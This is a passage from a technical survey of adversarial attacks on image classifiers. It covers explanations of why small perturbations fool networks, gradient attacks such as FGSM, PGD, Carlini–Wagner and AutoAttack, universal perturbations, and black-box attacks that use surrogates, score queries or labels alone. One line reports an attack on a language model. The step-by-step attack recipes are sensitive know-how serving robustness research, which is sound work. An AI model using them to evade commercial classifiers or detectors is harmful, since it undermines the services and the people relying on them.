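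Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits made at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. They also gave adversarial digits made for a maxout network to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF and maxout networks did so 54.3% of the time. These results support the claim about similar weights, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it did not explain every shared mistake.

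Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) later confirmed parts of the argument in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They searched around each of about 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures for the nearest points at which a network changes its answer, and found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions per picture in which such a point was close. The distance grew smoothly and slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial examples therefore fill large connected regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed, rather than scattered pockets.

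In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) gave a proof for networks with random weights, using inputs with d values and an L2 norm of √d. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes within distances much shorter than √d. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the output, and for large d that step is tiny compared with the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation, but the theorems cover only untrained networks, and training could make a network less linear.

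### Does a larger picture make the attack easier?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument about the number of inputs. If a picture has ten times as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, the attack moves the score ten times as far. But the unaltered picture's score also grows about tenfold, so the attacker still has to change each pixel by the same amount to cancel that score.

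They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, even though the large ones had 50 times as many pixels.

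They also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Changing its answer required turning the right half from black towards white, which would change a person's answer too. Because this classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, the example disproves the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

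The objection is weaker for deep networks, because engineers normally start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, so that ordinary scores stay about the same. If n weights have a size proportional to 1/√n, an aligned perturbation can still move the score by an amount proportional to √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) similarly proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This norm determines the rise in the loss that FGSM predicts.

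Trained networks show the same tendency. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank three collections of large pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each on one size, attacked them with many small gradient steps, and compared the most robust network at each size. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the network on 90% of the pictures was smaller at the largest size than at the smallest, by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, which the network had to match to the generator that made them. The typical change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5.

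Tanay and Griffin may have seen no such effect because they enlarged small digits by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail. They also used only linear classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not identify the cause, which could lie in high-dimensional geometry, the pictures or the architecture of the networks. Their results support the claim that more inputs make attacks easier in practice, but not Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for it.

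### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation. Real pictures make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, and they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. If the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the pictures hardly vary, it still separates the pictures correctly but passes very close to them.

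For example, suppose two classes of points in a plane cluster around −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis, with almost no vertical variation. A vertical boundary through zero separates them and lies at a distance of 1 from each centre. Tilting the boundary by 81 degrees changes almost no labels but reduces its distance from each centre to 0.16. An attacker can then cross it with a small, mostly vertical step, although vertical position doesn't help people tell the classes apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise would rarely point in the direction of such a step. In a related calculation, Tanay and Griffin assumed normally distributed data whose variance was a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2% of the points.

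They showed that overfitting can cause such a tilt. After replacing 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise, they trained two more linear classifiers. One used regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and its boundary stayed within 3 degrees of the ideal one. The other had no penalty and fitted every noisy picture, and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations, much like the one that had fooled GoogLeNet, fooled this second classifier. The perturbations that fooled well-regularised linear classifiers on MNIST were plainly visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7.

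For linear models, the experiments are convincing evidence that the angle of the boundary matters, as well as the number of inputs. For deep networks, boundary tilting was only a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. Tilting also cannot be the whole explanation. A tilted boundary fails in directions that lead out of the region real pictures occupy, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples within that region.

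### Curvature along the attack direction

The claim that deep networks are nearly linear is easier to test directly. A network whose hidden units replace negative values with zero divides the input space into regions, and within each region the network is exactly a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presented a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from each test picture to its FGSM version and another to a copy with random noise of the same size.

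For a normally trained MNIST network, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the pictures the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one. Neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, so the count alone doesn't show that the gradient changes much. Sotoudeh and Thakur conceded that the linear explanation only needs a reasonably constant gradient, so they also measured how much the gradient changed. Along the FGSM line, it differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

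Curvature measurements agree with them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, describes networks as almost linear in most random directions, which is why random noise has little effect, but highly curved in some adversarial directions. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that the input gradient of a CIFAR-10 network partly lines up with the direction in which the loss curves most. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

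Upward curvature in the loss helps the attacker by shortening the distance the input has to move. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the answer, and its slope in the attack direction is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker has to move the input a distance of 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4, the distance r solves r + 2r² = 1, which gives r = 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on curvature to test whether curvature causes the weakness. They attacked the networks with 20 small gradient steps and a budget of 8/255. One of these networks classified 36.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, compared with 0.0% for the same architecture after normal training. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Making the network more linear had made it harder to fool, although under the linear explanation, linearity causes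 the weakness.

The contradiction comes partly from wording, because a linear loss can be either steep or flat. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted networks whose output stays nearly constant around each training image, and a constant function is also linear, with a slope of zero. Their argument works best as a claim about steepness, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* supports this version by showing that a network's vulnerability closely follows the size of its input gradients. Normally trained networks are not close to linear in the directions that attackers use.

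### Why the attack works anyway

FGSM can work even if the linear explanation is false. It succeeds whenever the loss at the end of the step is high enough to change the network's answer. The slope at individual pixels may vary widely along the way, as long as the combined changes keep raising the loss. Curvature can even make the step more damaging than the first-order expansion predicts, as in the logistic regression example. The high error rates of 2014 therefore showed that the gradient's signs are useful for finding a harmful direction, but they could not show that the network was linear.

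*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Linearity helps gradient attacks work, but the sensitive directions depend on how the network packs many features into fewer dimensions, where they overlap and interfere. The paper also notes that researchers do not expect any single explanation to account for all adversarial examples. A well-known alternative is that networks rely on patterns in the data that are genuinely predictive but fragile.

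If networks were linear, a single step would also be the best possible attack within its budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports ImageNet error rates under FGSM of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a perturbation 16 times as large achieved little more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. The network classified 38.0% of the pictures correctly after FGSM, but only 0.2% when the attack divided the same budget among 20 small steps and computed a new gradient at each one.

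## Attacks that take many gradient steps

An attacker who takes one large step relies on the gradient at the original picture, but the gradient may change along the way. Suppose a picture can change along only one direction, by an amount d between −0.5 and 0.5, and the change raises the loss by d − 2d². The slope is 1 − 4d, which is positive at the start, so FGSM moves the full distance to d = 0.5. The loss there has risen by 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, so the attack gains nothing. An attacker who moves 0.05 at a time and recomputes the slope after each step reaches d = 0.25 after five steps, where the slope is zero and the rise in the loss is at its maximum of 0.125.

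Step size still matters. With steps of 0.1, the attacker would overshoot the peak and then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3, where the rise is 0.12.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with small steps:

1. Start with the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current picture.
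3. Add α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Clip every pixel value so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set the step size α to 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, where ε is the most any pixel may change. For an ε of 16, the attack took 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach that limit.

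They tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation pictures. FGSM again did little more damage at a budget of 32 than at 2. At 128 the network's accuracy was almost zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 and left the content of the pictures intact. Larger budgets did not increase the damage it did.

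An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, which is hardly a serious error. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed a targeted form, the iterative least-likely-class method. It repeats the targeted version of FGSM in small steps, using the gradient g_LL for the class that the model considers least likely for the original picture:

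x_new = clip(x − α · sign(g_LL)).

A dog might become an aeroplane. Even at fairly small budgets, this method made the network misclassify most of the pictures.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train them on adversarial examples. The attacker first adds a random perturbation that fits the budget, and then repeats

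x_new = Π(x + α · sign(g)),

where the projection Π replaces any picture outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The word "descent" is confusing, since the attacker wants the loss to rise, but raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

Under the max norm, projection is the same clipping that the basic iterative method uses. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign and, if the perturbation becomes longer than the budget, scales it down to that length. With a budget of 10, for example, the attacker multiplies every entry of a perturbation of length 14 by 10/14.

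The random start helps when the loss is flat around the original picture or the slope there leads to a low peak. An attacker can also run PGD from several starting points and keep any picture that fools the network. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five pictures. The runs ended at many peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at those peaks were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD.

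Extra PGD runs still helped the attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist PGD, and it misclassified 1.2% of unaltered test digits. The error rate was 4.4% under FGSM, 6.8% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 10.7% under 20 runs of 100 steps, which took 2,000 gradients per digit. This is compatible with the clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can change how the network classifies an image near the decision boundary.

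### Searching for the smallest change

With PGD, the attacker fixes the budget, ε, and makes the loss as high as possible. An attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget test normally gives the success rate for one value of ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives a perturbation size for each picture, from which researchers can work out the success rate at any budget.

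The L-BFGS attack of 2013, which made AlexNet see ostriches, is a minimum-norm attack. For a target class t, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that minimises

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t),

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second is low when the model answers t. A large c gives a small perturbation but may leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker tries different values and keeps the largest c that still works. (Szegedy and colleagues wrote "minimum c", apparently a slip.) L-BFGS solves the problem for each value of c, estimating the curvature of the function from recent gradients.

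DeepFool is much faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the fact that the nearest boundary point has an exact formula when the classifier is linear. If the score is f(x) = w · x + b and the answer depends on its sign, the shortest step to the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

The logistic regression model in the FGSM example had weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, and the input's score was 0.7. The squared length of the weights is 10, so r is −0.07 times the weights, or (−0.14, 0.07, −0.07, 0.14), with an L2 norm of 0.22. The FGSM perturbation had a larger norm, 0.4, but it also went well past the boundary.

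DeepFool attacks a deep network by approximating its score with a linear function, stepping to the boundary of that approximation, and repeating from the new image until the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, each iteration uses the differences in scores and gradients to estimate the distance to every other class, then steps towards the nearest one. The attacker then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, but it does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation.

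On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the picture's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. A laptop took 1.1 seconds per picture with DeepFool, more than 50 seconds with L-BFGS and 0.18 seconds with FGSM. The comparison was unfair to FGSM, which was designed for the max norm. It also used one ε for all the pictures, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared max norms instead, FGSM's perturbations on the same network were three times as large as DeepFool's, down from about five times in the L2 norm.

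### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a slower targeted attack that finds smaller perturbations. In its L2 version, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ).

The parts have the following roles:

- The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation.
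- The function f measures how far the target class t is from winning, using the scores before softmax. If dog scores 5, cat 3 and ship 1, and the target is ship, then f is 4. It falls to zero when ship draws level with the strongest rival.
- The margin κ (kappa) sets how clearly the target must win. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing once the target is level, so a slight later change may restore the old answer. With κ = 2, f keeps falling until the target leads by 2. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes κ as the least robustness that the attacker will accept in the altered picture.
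- The constant c sets the importance of a wrong answer relative to a small perturbation. The attacker searches for the smallest c that succeeds.
- The variable w replaces the pixels. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w, so the attacker can change w freely without clipping anything.

Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each picture and ran up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for each value. That makes up to 200,000 gradients from a single starting point. Most of these steps were a precaution, since in 92% of cases Adam took at most 1,000 steps to come within about 5% of its best result.

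They chose f after comparing seven functions on MNIST. With cross-entropy the attack always succeeded, but the perturbations were roughly 20% to 35% larger. A function based directly on the target's probability often failed, because softmax makes that probability almost flat around a confidently classified picture. The attacker therefore needs an enormous c to change the picture at all, and that same c outweighs the size term once the probability starts to rise.

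Carlini and Wagner found perturbations so small that rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels could undo them. When rounding broke an attack, they adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

Carlini and Wagner needed a different objective for the max norm. Its gradient depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so shrinking that change lets another pixel's change become the largest, and the search alternates between the two. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success.

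The table gives their results for this version with randomly chosen target classes. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. They averaged perturbation sizes over successful attacks only, measuring size as the max norm on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: average size | CIFAR-10: success | ImageNet: average size | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
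| FGSM | 0.029 | 51% | 0.064 | 2% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.014 | 100% | 0.010 | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 | 100% |

Taking several steps accounts for most of the improvement over FGSM. The basic iterative method needed a smaller average change than Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.0078 versus 0.0092) when they used the easiest target class for each CIFAR-10 picture, although they wrote that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case. Their attacks had a much clearer advantage under the L2 norm, where DeepFool's perturbations were about five times as large as theirs on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as large on ImageNet.

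### One perturbation for most pictures

All these attacks need a new computation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for a single perturbation v that stays within a budget and changes a network's answer on most pictures. They built it up from a collection of examples:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next picture x. If the network already gives x + v a different answer from x, move on.
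3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the answer, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the collection until v changes the answer on a large enough share of the pictures.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training pictures and a max-norm budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. On the 50,000 validation pictures, which were not used in the computation, these perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of each network's answers. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's answers. These fooling rates include changes to answers that were already wrong, so they are not exactly error rates.

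A universal perturbation takes time to compute, but the attacker can then add it to any new picture without computing a gradient. Each network has many such perturbations, and going through the same pictures in a different order produced ones that pointed in almost unrelated directions. Networks tended to assign the altered pictures to a few dominant classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), later methods needed only a few pictures, or no data at all.

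### AutoAttack

Anyone who tests a network with PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and a poor choice can make the network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack to remove these choices.

Its main component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. Each update keeps part of the previous movement. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the picture with the highest loss so far. In the one-dimensional example, halving a step of 0.1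 would take an attacker stuck at 0.2 straight to the peak at 0.25.

Auto-PGD also needs a suitable loss. If a classifier's scores are 500, 300 and 100, softmax gives the first class a probability that a computer rounds to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. For these scores it is −(500 − 300) / (500 − 100) = −0.5. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives the same result, so a network cannot hide its gradient from this loss by inflating its scores.

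The new loss, DLR, mattered more than the adjustable step size. Across 43 defended networks, replacing well-tuned PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when both used cross-entropy. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by another 5.5 points.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
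- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, run against the same number of target classes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares it with DeepFool, to which it adds random restarts and a pull back towards the original picture.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, so the test can still expose a weakness when one attack fails. One network classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but none under the version with targeted DLR. AutoAttack found more errors than the original evaluations did for all but one of 49 networks from published defences.

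Researchers still change AutoAttack's settings or use other attacks. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raised the reported accuracy by about 0.5%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposed letting a program choose the combination of attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD for its main results, and cited criticisms that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection is a drawback for an attacker who has to get past a detector, but it matters less in a test of whether any perturbation within the budget fools the classifier.

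### Cost and strength

The table compares the cost of the attacks with the settings that their designers used.

| Attack | Year | Aim | Gradients per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2013 | Smallest change | Not reported |
| FGSM | 2014 | High loss within a budget | 1 |
| DeepFool | 2015 | Smallest change | About 20 with ten classes |
| Basic iterative method | 2016 | High loss within a budget | 20 for a budget of 16 |
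| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 2016 | Smallest change | Up to 200,000 per starting point |
| Universal perturbation | 2016 | One change for most pictures | None once v is known |
| PGD | 2017 | High loss within a budget | 7 to 2,000 |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | Any wrong answer within a budget | Up to about 1,900, plus 5,000 queries |

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each attack 2,000 passes through the network per picture, with forward and backward passes counted separately. For each fixed-budget attack, they searched for the smallest ε at which it worked. An attack scored 100% if it always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On CIFAR-10 with the max norm, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, the basic iterative method 94.6%, FGSM 62.9%, Carlini–Wagner 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%. The limit disadvantaged Carlini–Wagner, which normally uses many more steps.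 DeepFool stopped after about 130 backward passes, leaving most of its 2,000 passes unused.

The basic iterative method thus came close to the best attacks when it had enough steps and a good search for ε. Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of their steps regardless of the size of the gradient, and the top-ranked ones all changed the step size during the attack. An attack's score also depended on its code. Under the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code and 26% with another library's. The library restarted the attack five times by default and so used up the allowance too early.

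Recent research still relies on these algorithms. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and universal perturbations among its test attacks. Some researchers are looking for better ways to take each step. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests a method that needs no projection. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker uses the current gradient g to compute x + ε · sign(g), where x is the original picture, and moves the current picture part of the way there. Both points are within the budget, so every point between them is too. In the experiments, the plain version of this method reduced accuracy more than PGD or either of its own two more complex variants, for all three types of model and both datasets. The experiments did not include Auto-PGD.

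*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tries to reduce the computation each step needs by predicting the gradient instead of computing it exactly. Its experiments are on language models, where a single step is often too weak. Even with exact gradients, the single-step attack FGSM succeeded in only 6% of attempts against Qwen3-4B.

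## Attacking a model without seeing its weights

Backpropagation requires the model's weights, which a commercial service does not release. A user who submits a picture receives an answer, sometimes with probabilities. An attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and try the perturbed picture on the target. They can also query the target many times and use its answers to work out how to change the picture.

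### Borrowing a gradient from a surrogate

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model it was not made for. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Targeted PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255 succeeded on the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time.

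An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's own answers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described the procedure in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*:

1. Collect a small set of pictures of the right general kind, such as handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
4. From each picture, make a new one by moving the pixels along the sign of the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label.
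5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

Step 4 creates new pictures by shifting existing ones in directions that quickly change the surrogate's answer, so the target's labels for them help locate its decision boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind to train a surrogate whose adversarial examples fooled the target 84% of the time. They did not need to know the target's architecture.

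Attackers can often use a public model as the surrogate instead of training their own, but a perturbation can fit its surrogate too closely and exploit quirks that the target lacks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) reduced this problem by attacking an ensemble of surrogates, adding up their losses and following the gradient of the total. A perturbation that fools several different networks is more likely to fool the target too.

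Momentum helps for a similar reason. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient g with a running total m:

m_new = μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁, x_new = Π(x + α · sign(m_new)).

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient alternates between 3 and −1. PGD would move the pixel back and forth. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel keeps moving in one direction. The usual explanation is that directions that persist over many steps reflect the broad shape of the loss, which models tend to share, while brief reversals come from the surrogate's details.

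Attackers can also vary the picture before computing each gradient. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, make five copies at every step. They multiply the brightness of the copies by factors from 0.25 to 4, scale each colour channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and average the gradients. Other attacks resize and pad the picture, and *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) crops it at random. A perturbation that still works after such changes depends less on how one particular network processes the picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports weaker transfer to commercial models without these aids, and uses both an ensemble and input variation to attack those models.

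### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can measure the gradient by changing one input at a time. Take the logistic regression model from the FGSM example, with weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2 and an input of (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3). The attacker does not know the weights. They send the input twice, with the first value raised to 0.61 and then lowered to 0.59, and the model returns probabilities of 0.6726 and 0.6637 for the correct class. The losses are 0.39659 and 0.40987, and the estimated gradient is

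(0.39659 − 0.40987) / (0.61 − 0.59) = −0.664.

The exact value, from the weights, is also −0.664.

Rounding makes the gradient harder to estimate. If the service returned whole percentages, raising or lowering the second input by 0.01 would give 67% both times, and the estimate would be zero. Changing it by 0.1 in each direction would give 64% and 70%, for an estimated gradient of 0.30. The true value is 0.33, but the estimate is close enough for FGSM, which uses only the sign.

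At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 301,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. To use fewer queries, attackers change all the pixels at once in a random direction, measure the slope along it, and average the results over perhaps 50 directions. This takes 100 queries per step, whatever the size of the picture. The estimate is noisy, but its errors partly cancel over many steps. Other score-based attacks, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, do not estimate a gradient.

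### Following the boundary with labels alone

Some services return only a label, which usually stays the same when a pixel changes slightly. A decision-based attack can work with the label alone. It starts from an input that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original input.

In the logistic regression example, the attacker could start from (0, 1, 0, 1), which the model puts in class 0. The boundary lies 19% of the way along the straight line from the original input to this point. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. After ten queries, the attacker has located the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. The input found this way differs from the original by at most 0.13 in any value, close to the 0.12 that the best possible attack would need.

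The first crossing point in a large picture is usually much further from the original. The attacker then tries small random changes around it, averages those that produce a wrong label, and compares them with those that do not to estimate roughly which way the boundary faces. The attacker steps in that direction, searches back towards the original and repeats.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when the model returns only labels instead of scores. Its targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, limited to a max-norm perturbation of 0.05, needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores and about 2.7 million with labels alone. Later label-only methods need far fewer queries.

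| Method | What the target returns | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public surrogate | Nothing | 0 |
| Training a surrogate (2016) | Labels | 6,400 in total, for any number of pictures |
| One gradient, pixel by pixel, at 224 × 224 | Scores | About 301,000 per step |
| Random directions, targeted (2018) | Scores | 11,550 per picture (median) |
| Square Attack, as used in AutoAttack | Scores | Up to 5,000 per picture |
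| Label-only attack, targeted (2018) | Labels | About 2.7 million per picture (median) |

Queries cost money, and a service can detect thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account. A transfer attack avoids both problems, but the attacker cannot correct a perturbation that fails.

### Why the same perturbation fools different models

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models learning similar weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced it to the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct class. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally.

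Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier choose it.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

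The new classifier was right on 63.3% of the test pictures when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. When every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs were labelled "cat", it scored 43.7%. The fixed-target result is more informative, because a classifier that relied on what people see would have learned to call every dog a cat. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary cats. Models that learn the same patterns would be open to the same perturbations. To support this, they trained five architectures on the altered pictures and found that the first model's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures.

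Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations may not matter. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled, correctly classified 91% of MNIST digits. A model's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, so the experiment with perturbed pictures could be another example of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

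Ilyas and colleagues replied that the copied knowledge could not help on normal pictures unless the underlying features were useful. That answers part of the objection, but Wallace's result still shows that learning from mislabelled pictures does not prove anything specific to adversarial perturbations. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) raised the narrower problem that the perturbations may contain faint traces of robust features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version.

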